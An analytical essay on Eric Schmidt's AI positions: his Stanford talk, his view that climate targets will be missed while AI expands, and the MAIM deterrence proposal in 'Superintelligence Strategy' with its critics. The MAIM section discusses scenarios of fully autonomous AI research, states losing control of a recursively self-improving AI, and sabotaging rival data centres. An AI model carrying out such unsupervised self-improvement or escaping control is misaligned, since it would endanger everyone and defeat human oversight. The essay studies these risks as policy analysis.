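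Schmidt's statement did not mention TikTok. His spokesperson declined to comment when Fortune reported the advice about copying the app, according to *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok's IP* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Schmidt did not withdraw his remarks on China, weapons or electricity either, though few reporters had asked about those.

He also continued to oppose remote work in general. On the All-In podcast in September 2025, he criticised it again and said that American technology workers were competing with Chinese workers who worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns U.S. tech workers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) mentions the earlier apology alongside these remarks. They are consistent with it, since he had apologised only for what he said about Google.

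Schmidt's remark about Google is also relevant to his books, beyond the argument over office hours. After he left the class, Brynjolfsson told the students that people at Google gave another reason for their slowness. They had feared that language models could be misused, until competitors forced them to act. Staff at another large company had told him that they were releasing a feature they had meant to hold back, because their rivals were releasing it. *Genesis* warns that governments will put speed ahead of safety in this way (caution 4). If the people at Google were right, Schmidt was blaming the company for falling behind when caution was part of the reason. But their explanation flatters Google, so they had an interest in giving it.

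### Testing and regulation

Schmidt supported some government oversight of AI. He said that an informal group he led had worked out the reasoning behind President Biden's executive order on AI. Under the order, developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high. Schmidt admitted that his group's number was arbitrary, and he expected such distinctions to disappear as companies learned to train parts of a model separately and combine them.

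The group had spent a year on the harder problem of finding a danger that a model has learned when nobody knows what to ask it. For example, a model might discover a harmful way to mix chemicals that no examiner has thought of. Schmidt expected a new industry of companies that use AI systems to attack other AI systems and expose what those systems have learned.

These proposals fit the call for safeguards (caution 7). They fall short of the call to align AI before it becomes superhuman (caution 6), because testers may find the limits of what a system can do without learning its goals. Schmidt compared advanced AI to teenagers, whose thoughts adults can't fully understand, and said that understanding a system's limits was "probably the best outcome we can get". He was talking about AI in general and did not discuss superintelligence.

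He had less patience with rules that restrict research. He said Europe was "screwed up because of Brussels" and that the EU's AI law still made American-style research there very difficult.

### Drones for Ukraine

Schmidt told the class that he had become "a licensed arms dealer". He was angry at Russian tanks firing on apartment buildings and had started a company with Sebastian Thrun, a former Stanford professor, to use AI in what he called robotic war and to make the robots cheaper. Brynjolfsson described the goal as $500 drones that could destroy $5 million tanks. At those prices, the defender could lose thousands of drones for each tank and still spend less than the attacker. Schmidt hoped such drones would make land invasions practically impossible.

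Schmidt did not say in the talk whether a person would choose the drones' targets, and nobody asked. It is therefore unclear from the talk whether lethal force would remain under human control (caution 1).

His strategic argument is harder to reconcile with *Genesis*. Asked whether drones favour defence, he replied that the attacker always has the advantage, so a country is better off with "a very strong offense". But building a strong offensive force can set off the security dilemma that his co-written *Foreign Affairs* essay describes. Schmidt was, however, thinking of a country already under attack, where the dilemma matters much less.

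### The lead over China

When a student asked about competition with China, Schmidt summed up the findings of the commission he had chaired as "we're ahead, we need to stay ahead", and doing so would take a lot of money. He thought the United States was about ten years ahead in the most advanced chips and a couple of years ahead in AI, and that export controls would lengthen the AI lead. A month later he told Bloomberg the AI lead was probably two or three years, "which in my world is an eternity", as Barinka and colleagues reported.

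Schmidt did not mention talks with China (caution 3). The omission does not contradict that caution, since the student had asked about competition. But a country with a long lead can negotiate, or wait for better alignment, at much less risk than one a few months ahead. In April 2024 Schmidt believed the lead was large, and he still recommended widening it. He later cut his estimate of the lead sharply and used the smaller lead as a reason for urgency.

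### Money and electricity

Schmidt said that only three companies were then building the most advanced models, and that their lead seemed to be growing. He said the big companies were telling him they needed $10 billion, $50 billion or even $100 billion, and that his close friend Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought it would take about $300 billion, perhaps more.

*Genesis* warns that such companies may become too powerful for governments to control (caution 8). Schmidt expected the same few companies to keep dominating, because only they could pay for the data centres, and he doubted that governments would break them up. This seemed to trouble him only where universities were concerned, and he was pushing for them to have their own data centres so that researchers would not have to wait for computing credits from Google. Asked about countries that could not afford to take part, he said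 that "the rich get richer and the poor do the best they can".

Schmidt was more worried about electricity. After calculating how much energy Altman's plans would need, he had gone to the White House the previous Friday to say that the United States did not have enough power and should become "best friends with Canada". He recommended Canada because it had plenty of hydropower and was a trusted ally, and did not mention the climate, though hydropower produces little carbon dioxide. The alternative was money from the Arab states, which he thought would not follow American security rules.

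## The October 2024 remark that climate targets will be missed anyway

In April 2024 Schmidt was worried that the United States would not have enough electricity for AI. That autumn he addressed how generating that electricity would affect the climate, at the AI + Energy Summit in Washington, which his think tank, SCSP, organised. The press reported his remark in October, and Disconnect dates the summit to 1 October, but SCSP's *Memo to the President on AI & Energy* (2024) gives 26 September. SCSP's date is more likely to be right because it ran the event.

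### What he said at the summit

Schmidt first mentioned better batteries and power lines as ways to limit the harm, according to Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers*, which drew on a Business Insider report. He then said that all of this would be "swamped by the enormous needs of this new technology". He called AI a universal technology and "the arrival of an alien intelligence". He acknowledged that people might make mistakes in using it, but said that "we're not going to get there through conservation".

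Windows Central reports that Schmidt was next asked whether AI could advance without damaging the environment. Disconnect reports the question as whether his ambitions for AI were compatible with climate targets. Schmidt replied that we would miss the climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He admitted that AI's needs would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI and still have the problem.

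News outlets quoted him differently. The headline of Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024) had him saying that we are "never" going to meet the goals. Axios's version, which the Daily Caller News Foundation repeated, is milder because it begins "My own opinion is". "We're not organized" makes more sense as a comment on countries than on one company, and Disconnect understood it that way. The Foundation, however, took him to mean Google's own goal of reaching net zero by 2030, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. Google was struggling with that goal, since its emissions had risen 48% since 2019.

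### The steps of the argument

Schmidt claims that countries will miss their climate targets whether or not they build AI, that saving energy can't make up for what AI will use, and that AI will find ways to cut more emissions than it produces. He concludes that nobody should hold AI back for the sake of the climate.

The first claim made the headlines, but it supports the conclusion least. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so each additional tonne adds to it whether or not a target has been missed. A world that misses a two-degree limit by a tenth of a degree is better off than one that misses it by half a degree. If harm grows faster than temperature, as many economists assume, an extra tonne does more damage after the targets are missed than before.

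If Schmidt is right about the targets, he can answer the objection that countries were on course to meet them until AI came along. It would still not follow that AI's emissions are harmless.

His second claim is about conservation, which is only one way to limit emissions. Demand for electricity can grow without emissions growing if the new supply is clean. SCSP made this point in its memo of 12 ideas from the day, saying that AI's huge demand could speed up the move to clean energy if the country was "proactive" about reshaping its infrastructure. The memo cites Schmidt only for his count of the world's largest AI training sites and leaves out his remark about climate goals. A government that followed SCSP's advice might let companies build as many data centres as they liked but require clean power for them. This would constrain AI somewhat, but much less than a cap on its electricity use.

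The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the third claim, and follows only if unconstrained AI would cut emissions by more than constrained AI would, after subtracting the emissions from the extra data centres. If a constraint delayed AI's discoveries by two years, for example, the benefit of having no constraint would be two years' use of those discoveries rather than their whole value.

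### The version he gave Congress

Schmidt made a fuller case in his testimony to Congress on 9 April 2025, transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). Guthrie, the chairman, recalled that Schmidt had said in his Library of Congress presentation that AI could solve climate change, and asked him how.

Schmidt replied that the industry's needs were too great to give up any source of energy, and that this made sense even "knowing that climate change is real" and a problem. He said that AI's ability to plan and discover would let Americans develop new materials and energy sources, and that the country should invest now in whatever way it could because "the future will be so much cleaner and so much more efficient".

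His argument to Congress is better than the one he gave at the summit, because it no longer relies on missed targets. It is also more confident, since he had called his position a bet at the summit but told Congress what the future "will be".

At the same hearing, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that Schmidt had once supported moving away from fossil fuels for baseload power, the supply that runs around the clock, and asked why his views had changed. Schmidt did not dispute this, and said the country had no choice because renewables might get it only 25% or 30% of the way. But when Joyce suggested that renewables could not supply data centres reliably, Schmidt disagreed, and said that renewables with batteries now cost roughly the same as new natural gas. He wanted companies to build everything and let the market choose.

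He said he was investing in fusion, but that it would not arrive soon enough to meet the need, and that the current plan was mostly natural gas plus renewables. He also told Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, that the energy industry builds things that last 40 years. Under the bet, long-lived equipment would therefore produce the extra emissions before the cleaner energy arrived.

In a March 2026 article for Fortune, Schmidt urged technology firms to build data centres next to their own sources of power. His company, Bolt, develops such sites. His reasons were household electricity bills and America's need to lead in AI. He did not mention the climate or say whether the power should be clean.

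### Data centres' emissions and the cuts AI could bring

The best figures for testing the bet come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. In the agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) estimate that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and they expect that to reach 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's demand. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres' consumption grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, and consumption by data centres built for AI grew even faster.

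Schmidt was right that efficiency would not keep up with demand. Spencer and Singh report that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, a rate they believe is unprecedented in the history of energy. Total consumption still rose because more people used AI and because some newer uses, such as video generation and agents that carry out long tasks, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

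Data centres' emissions are smaller than the alarm about them might suggest. The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 analysis, puts the carbon dioxide from generating their electricity at about 180 million tonnes a year, or 0.5% of the 35 billion tonnes released worldwide by burning fuel. It projects around 350 million tonnes in 2035.

The IEA estimated in 2025 that existing uses of AI could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if they were widely adopted. AI can help find methane leaks, tune furnaces and cement kilns, choose better routes for vehicles, and run heating and cooling with about 10% less energy. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring.

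The bet's result in 2035 therefore depends on how much of this potential energy users achieve:

| Share of the potential achieved | Emissions avoided (million tonnes) | Emissions from data centres (million tonnes) | Net change (million tonnes) | Net change as a share of 2024 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 350 | +210 | +0.6% |
| 25% | 350 | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 700 | 350 | −350 | −1% |
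| 100% | 1,400 | 350 | −1,050 | −3% |

A quarter of the potential savings would be enough to offset the data centres' emissions. The comparison slightly overstates AI's emissions, because the 350 million tonnes include data centres that store photographs and stream films, which people would use anyway. However, achieving all the potential savings would still leave 97% of today's emissions. In an article for RiEnergia, IEA analysts concluded that fears of AI supercharging climate change "appear overstated", as do expectations that AI alone will solve the emissions problem.

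The table makes Schmidt's argument look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, a limit on the largest data centres might prevent few of the savings it lists. Spencer and Singh point out that the models used to run factories and power grids are often small and trained on specialised data, and typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the general-purpose models behind most of the growth in demand. Some of the savings do depend on the large models, since methods developed for them spread to scientific ones, and researchers increasingly use language models in their work.

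The other complication is economic growth. If AI makes people richer, they will buy and travel more. Using economic modelling from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Spencer and Singh estimate that this could add between 6 and 19 exajoules to the world's energy demand in 2035 (an exajoule is about 278 terawatt-hours). They put the possible savings from AI at 13.5 exajoules, so growth alone could offset them. They warn against subtracting one figure from the other because both are uncertain, especially the estimate for growth. The effect on emissions would also depend on how clean the additional energy was.

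Schmidt would probably object that these forecasts assume a modest AI. In the OECD's modelling, AI raises world output by at most 3.8% by 2035, whereas he told Congress that the AI revolution was "underhyped". But a more powerful AI would increase both the emissions AI prevents and the emissions it causes. Spencer and Singh mention one scenario in which AGI makes the economy grow by 18% a year. At that rate output doubles in a little over four years, and emissions would rise very quickly unless the energy supply became clean just as fast.

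### What would have to happen, and by when

Breaking even in 2035 would require energy users to adopt the existing tools far more widely than they have so far. The IEA warned in 2025 that there was "no momentum" to ensure this adoption, and that the tools' total effect could be marginal. It also warned of rebound effects, in which savings lead people to consume more. For example, self-driving cars might be efficient but still raise emissions by drawing passengers away from trains.

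The position had not improved much a year later, when Eco-Business published *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier to deployment. Limited access to data is another, since only 10% of the world's electricity consumption is in places with policies that make electricity data openly available.

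AI would have to do far more than offset its own emissions to solve the climate problem, as Schmidt hopes it will. It would have to find better ways to produce and store energy, and companies would then have to build the technology almost everywhere. Some results suggest that the first step is possible. At one American laboratory, according to Spencer and Singh, AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations, and one candidate might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%.

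Building a new power source takes longer than inventing it. More than 100 countries have net-zero targets dated between 2030 and 2070. Suppose AI produces an ideal power source in 2035 and a country aims for net zero by 2050. If its power plants last 40 years, as Schmidt said, and owners replace them only when they wear out, about a fortieth will be replaced each year. The new source would have replaced about 37.5% of the old plants by 2050. To meet the target, owners would have to close working plants. They might do so willingly if the new source cost less to build than the old plants cost to run. Otherwise, a government would have to make them.

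What companies build in the meantime also matters. Technology firms signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, and they had agreements that might eventually support 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors. The IEA expects the first of these reactors around 2030. At the hearing where Schmidt testified, David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, said renewables and storage would make up 93% of the capacity added to American grids in 2025. But developers who can't wait for a grid connection are turning to gas. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. On-site gas is one form of what Schmidt recommended in Fortune, and each plant that runs for 40 years makes his bet on AI less likely to succeed.

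### The critics and a reply

Disconnect objected that Schmidt had offered only two futures, one in which the world misses its targets without AI and one in which it emits even more but has AI to help. He did not consider a third, in which countries take the climate seriously and do without generative AI. Disconnect argued that this excused the technology industry from responsibility for its rising emissions.

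Others distrust even the cautious figures. In *Report estimates AI energy demands will quadruple in the next few years*, Bentley quotes a critic who called the IEA's first report on AI, published in 2025, a "welcome gift" to the Trump administration and the technology companies. The critic wanted the agency to tell governments how to regulate data centres.

Schmidt could reply that the third future is not a realistic option. He was predicting what governments would do, and did not say that he welcomed it. Stopping AI would not bring the targets within reach either, because data centres cause such a small share of emissions. The bet also risks only a small rise in emissions. Suppose that letting AI grow adds 1% to the world's emissions, and that a breakthrough in energy would cut them by 20%. If AI has a one in 20 chance of producing that breakthrough, the expected cut equals the increase,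 and someone who expects superintelligence within a decade will think the chance is much higher.

That is a serious argument, and I think it defeats the case for governments restricting AI mainly because of its carbon emissions, but they could still require data centres to use clean power. To justify rejecting this milder constraint, Schmidt would have to show that it would greatly reduce the chance of a breakthrough. Such a large effect seems unlikely if, as he told Congress, renewables with batteries cost about as much as new gas, though the requirement might cause some delay where clean power is slow to connect.

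His argument also has an internal difficulty. He said the world would miss its targets because it was not organised to meet them, but the obstacles the IEA describes, such as missing skills, closed data and outdated regulation, are failures of organisation too. If people are too disorganised to use the technology they have, they may be too disorganised to use what AI invents. His best answer is that a cheap enough invention spreads without much planning, but that requires AI to make clean energy much cheaper, not merely possible.

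### The remark and the books' cautions

None of the eight cautions in Schmidt's books is about limiting AI's electricity use, so refusing to constrain AI for the sake of the climate doesn't contradict their specific advice. His hope that AI will solve climate change agrees with *Genesis*.

The remark also follows the book's reasoning about threats to human survival, that relying on flawless human performance may be riskier than relying on AI. At the summit, Schmidt applied much the same reasoning to the climate, arguing that people are not organised enough, so it is better to bet on AI.

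Schmidt was answering a question about the environment, and he rejected a constraint on AI's energy use. The remark would contradict *Genesis* if he had meant that nobody should constrain AI for any reason, because the book calls for safeguards in every system (caution 7) and favors delaying superhuman AI until it is aligned (caution 6). A stricter reader could object that he called AI an alien intelligence and said that people might misuse it, then moved straight on to why they should build more. *Genesis* gives such misuse far more attention than he did on stage.

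## The 2025 proposal to deter bids for AI dominance

In autumn 2024 Schmidt opposed constraining AI to protect the climate, but a few months later he co-wrote a proposal to constrain the most ambitious AI projects for the sake of national survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states would refrain from bidding for AI dominance for fear that rivals would sabotage their projects.

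### A strategy in three parts

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that a rival state could use superintelligence to build weapons no one could defend against, that terrorists could use AI to make viruses or attack infrastructure, and that people could lose control of AI. MAIM is the deterrence part of their answer, alongside nonproliferation and competitiveness.

Nonproliferation is aimed mainly at terrorists and criminals. Governments would track advanced AI chips, much as they track uranium and plutonium, and stop smugglers from diverting the chips. Companies would guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. They would also train models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or hacking.

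Competitiveness means keeping up with China in the ordinary uses of AI. The paper recommends making advanced chips in the United States, because the country depends on factories in Taiwan, which China might blockade or invade. It also recommends bringing AI and drones into the armed forces, and writing laws for AI agents that act on people's behalf.

This is compatible with MAIM's aim of preventing a race because the three authors object to only one way of competing, which they call an intelligence recursion. They define this form of recursive self-improvement as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as opposed to research in which AI assists people. Their strategy allows the United States to have the best chips and models, but not to hand its AI research over to machines in the hope of leaving everyone else behind.

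### The case against a crash programme

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to obtain AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be a mistake, because it assumes that China would do nothing while the United States built something that might dominate or destroy it. The data centres would be too large and too hot to keep secret, and Chinese intelligence would be looking for them.

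*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a branching diagram of what might follow if the United States began a project to build superintelligence. China might sabotage the project, the Americans might lose control of their system, or they might keep control but fail to get a decisive weapon from it. In one branch, the United States outpaces China, avoids sabotage and keeps control of its recursively self-improving AI, but achieves neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a grave escalation. According to the paper, the typical result of such a project would be extreme escalation, and the worst foreseeable result would be the death of everyone.

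*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects both leaving AI developers alone and a voluntary moratorium, which it argues states would be unlikely to keep without a way to verify and enforce it. Schmidt had likewise answered "No, no" to a slowdown in December 2024. But MAIM would itself delay superintelligence if it worked, because states would put off the fastest route to it for fear of each other. Schmidt has not presented MAIM as a restraint on pace.

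### Why a rival would act

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that is behind in AI has a reason to sabotage the leader's project without first working out whether the leader would keep control of it. If the leader starts a recursion and loses control, the resulting AI may threaten everybody, including the follower. If the leader keeps control, it may acquire weapons that nobody can resist, perhaps including a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. The paper compares this imbalance to that between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs.

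Promises from the leader would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, observe that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the difficulty as a game. The leader signals its intentions, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The rival therefore has to decide before it can know what kind of state it is dealing with. A signal is useful if it makes later exploitation worse for the leader, but it is hard to think of a consequence that would still matter to a country nobody could resist.

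The assumption that superintelligence brings dominance is open to doubt. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney point out that progress may stay gradual, that China could steal the leading model, and that nuclear forces might survive any attack that AI made possible. A reader defending the proposal replied below their article that what matters is the gap in capability between states. If progress speeds up sharply, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability.

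The paper arranges the options of a state that decides to intervene on an escalation ladder. The first step is espionage, such as hacking an AI company's internal messages. The state may then turn to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come next, then physical attacks on the data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the state in the lead a chance to back down and shows it that its rival is serious.

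*Superintelligence Strategy* says in an appendix that it does not advocate attacks. It argues that states would consider sabotage anyway, and that MAIM already describes the situation the AI powers are in, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. Its recommendations are meant to make that situation less dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney object, with some justification, that the paper does not clearly separate its prediction from its advice.

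"Superintelligence Strategy" gives advice that is meant to keep a limited attack from turning into a war. Rivals should discuss which projects they would find intolerable, develop better cyberweapons so that nobody has to resort to missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They should also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check for a forbidden project without revealing a company's secrets. They should avoid fortifying their data centres, because an invulnerable project would leave rivals with no limited way of stopping it.

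Under the advice against fortification, each country would leave its most valuable industry open to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. But the advice fits badly with the nonproliferation part of the strategy, because companies would need security good enough to keep out a terrorist group but not Chinese intelligence. In a later analysis, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney accepts this consequence and lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race.

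### A leader six months ahead

Wildeford and Delaney describe an American lead of roughly six months. If AI capability doubles every six months, a state with that lead stays twice as capable as its follower. If the leader then starts a recursion that makes its research ten times faster, it goes through ten doublings in six months while the follower goes through one. The ratio between them grows from 2 to 1, which the follower could tolerate, to about 1,000 to 1, which it has good reason to fear.

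Whether the leader should bid for dominance depends on how likely the follower is to stop it, how likely the leader is to lose control, and what the follower will do if the leader holds back. In an invented example, mutual restraint is worth 0 to the leader, sole control of superintelligence +100, loss of control −300, and a bid stopped by sabotage −40, which accounts for wrecked equipment and some risk of war. If nobody interferes and the chance of losing control is 10%, a bid is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping it, the bid is worth 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 40 = −20.

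| Chance that sabotage stops the bid | Chance of losing control if it doesn't | If the leader holds back, the follower... | Value of bidding | Value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | holds back too | −20 | 0 | Hold back |
| 30% | 10% | holds back too | +30 | 0 | Bid |
| 30% | 30% | holds back too | −26 | 0 | Hold back |
| 80% | 10% | has a 50% chance of dominating the leader (−100) | −20 | −50 | Bid |

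If the chance of losing control is 10%, deterrence works when sabotage is more than 60% likely to succeed. If the chance of losing control is 30%, the leader should hold back even if nobody threatens it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) builds a more elaborate model of two states that can race or pause, and looks for the costs at which pausing is in a state's own interest. The model includes the size of the lead because a frontrunner can pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners.

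The last row is the most difficult case for MAIM. The leader faces the same threat as in the first row but bids anyway because it doesn't trust the follower to hold back. Deterrence therefore requires both a threat against the leader and a way for the leader to stop the follower or see that the follower has stopped.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised a different difficulty in an early commentary. They argued that a state loses its programme whether it halts the programme itself or rivals destroy it, so it may as well try. In the numbers above, this replaces −40 with something close to 0, and almost any chance of success then makes a bid worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research and make its intentions obvious. They also want threats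 to target the riskiest methods, so that a state has safer ones to turn to. This suggests a better answer to RAND than the cost of protection, provided the line is drawn narrowly. A state that gives up only the recursion keeps its data centres and everything else it does with them, all of which it would lose if rivals destroyed the data centres.

The six-month lead also matters to the saboteur. An attack that delays the leader by four months still leaves it two months ahead. If the delay is nine months, the follower moves three months ahead, provided it keeps working. Everyone should then worry about the follower, and the leader will want to attack it in turn. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, has seen something similar in tabletop exercises. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he reports that the players for the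 United States and China commonly sabotaged each other and continued more slowly. He had not seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development, though he admits that the sample is small.

### Detecting a bid and drawing the line

A threat to punish a recursion deters nobody if the state making it can't tell that a recursion is under way. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Wildeford and Delaney add that states may learn to spread their computing across many sites or put it underground. Even if they did neither, MIRI points out, a foreign government would have to judge from a distance what a rival's next model will be able to do. The developers themselves can't reliably predict this, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training.

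Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off a lot of heat, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that intelligence agencies exist to spy on rivals. These are good reasons to think that a state could find a rival's data centres, but weaker reasons to think it could tell what they are being used for. The same data centre can run AI that writes commercial software one week and designs its own successor the next, and the building may look the same from above.

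Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line that would trigger an attack. Without them its threat isn't credible, but it needs a credible threat to get them. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that would be closer to blackmail than to arms control. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would prefer being able to see and check each other's projects to an all-out race. That may well be true, and it is a reason to negotiate, but it does not make the original threat more credible.

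It is also unclear how much progress toward superintelligence should trigger a response, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing problem". A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence gradually, without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. A recursion that took days or weeks might also finish before anyone responded.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the paper does name a line: a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation without people. They also say that most projections have such a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence. They argue that deterrence can work even without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by taking down the power grid. Delaney makes a similar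 point about Russian pilots, who seem to fly more carefully near NATO's borders than they would if no Russian aircraft were ever shot down.

These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they all involve events that everyone recognises once they have happened. When a power grid fails, people argue about who did it and how to respond. But a company that gives its research to AI one task at a time may cross the line without its rivals, or even its own managers, being able to say when. Hendrycks and Khoja's best suggestion is to use inspections to agree on earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. Abecassis also wants an earlier line, such as the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can observe. He acknowledges that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

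### Whether sabotage would lead to war

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats and extends the objections that he, Rehman and Mueller had made for RAND. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. It would also encourage haste, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. In the RAND work, all three feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia and might start a war by misreading what it saw.

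States may also be able to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that under the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders could decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If sabotage can only delay a project, as Abecassis believes, a state that wants to deter a determined rival will have to threaten targets outside AI, which is much more likely to lead to a wider war.

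Hendrycks and Khoja mainly defend MAIM by arguing that these dangers come from the race, not from MAIM. A frightened state with poor intelligence might attack too early even if no one had proposed the theory. Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might even prefer a preventive war if it could neither disrupt the leading projects nor steal their models. On this view, MAIM gives states smaller steps to take first, which they can explain to each other in advance.

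Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger exists without the doctrine, but that doesn't show that the doctrine reduces it. Governments may use sabotage sooner once they regard it as a legitimate response, and Hendrycks and Khoja want norms to become more accepting of it. They reject RAND's description of such threats as "unilateral and coercive" and say that the state bidding for total power is the aggressor. To accept this, a threatened government would have to agree that its project was a bid for total power, and governments seldom describe their own projects that way.

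Technology could also remove the lower steps of the escalation ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence because it slows both sides, warns that AI projects may become very hard to hack or infiltrate, which would leave missiles as the only threat and make the standoff dangerously unstable. The advice against fortification is therefore especially important, but companies will tend to ignore it because they have ordinary commercial reasons to keep out hackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that nuclear powers would fire missiles at each other's data centres, but considers this more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

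### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAD works because each side keeps weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither gains by striking first. Under MAIM, the threatened state acts before anyone has attacked it. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference as a formula. V is what a state would gain by winning a nuclear war with a first strike, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage the state suffers if the strike fails, and I is a loss it incurs whether or not the strike succeeds. A strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, V must exceed about 122 for a state that is 90% sure of disarming its enemy, and 9,100 for one that is only 10% sure. Arsenals that can survive an attack make π small,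 so no state has reason to strike first.

The corresponding formula for the AGI race does not include D. One state does not make a catastrophe less likely by waiting, because its rival may build the dangerous system anyway, so even an enormous expected disaster gives neither state a reason to stop. This result assumes that nothing stops the rival, and MAIM is an attempt to provide a way to stop it. If sabotage reliably stopped anyone who went ahead, waiting would reduce the risk and D would matter again.

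According to Wildeford and Delaney, MAIM lacks MAD's clear trigger, visible attacks, easy attribution and shared understanding, and nobody knows whether sabotage would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether a state's weapons survive a first strike. Nor does it depend on attribution, because the prospect of failure can deter a government from a project even if it would never learn who was responsible.

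They offer America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer comparison. The comparison does answer the complaint that MAIM lacks a means of retaliation. But Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. Sabotaging an equal is much riskier than sabotaging a weaker state, and the Iranian example offers little guidance on how a conflict between equals would end.

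### Estimates and alternatives after the reply

After Hendrycks and Khoja replied, Delaney returned to the subject, broke the argument into claims and gave each a probability. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but a reader who disagrees can say which one is wrong. Success by this measure might also be modest, since a delay of exactly six months would only cancel a six-month lead.

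Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy. In what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also disperse and harden their data centres, add spare capacity, improve their intelligence gathering and prepare society for attacks that use AI. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making America's AI industry resilient. Their strategy would preserve leaders' options however AI develops, without aiming to win the AI race or slow it.

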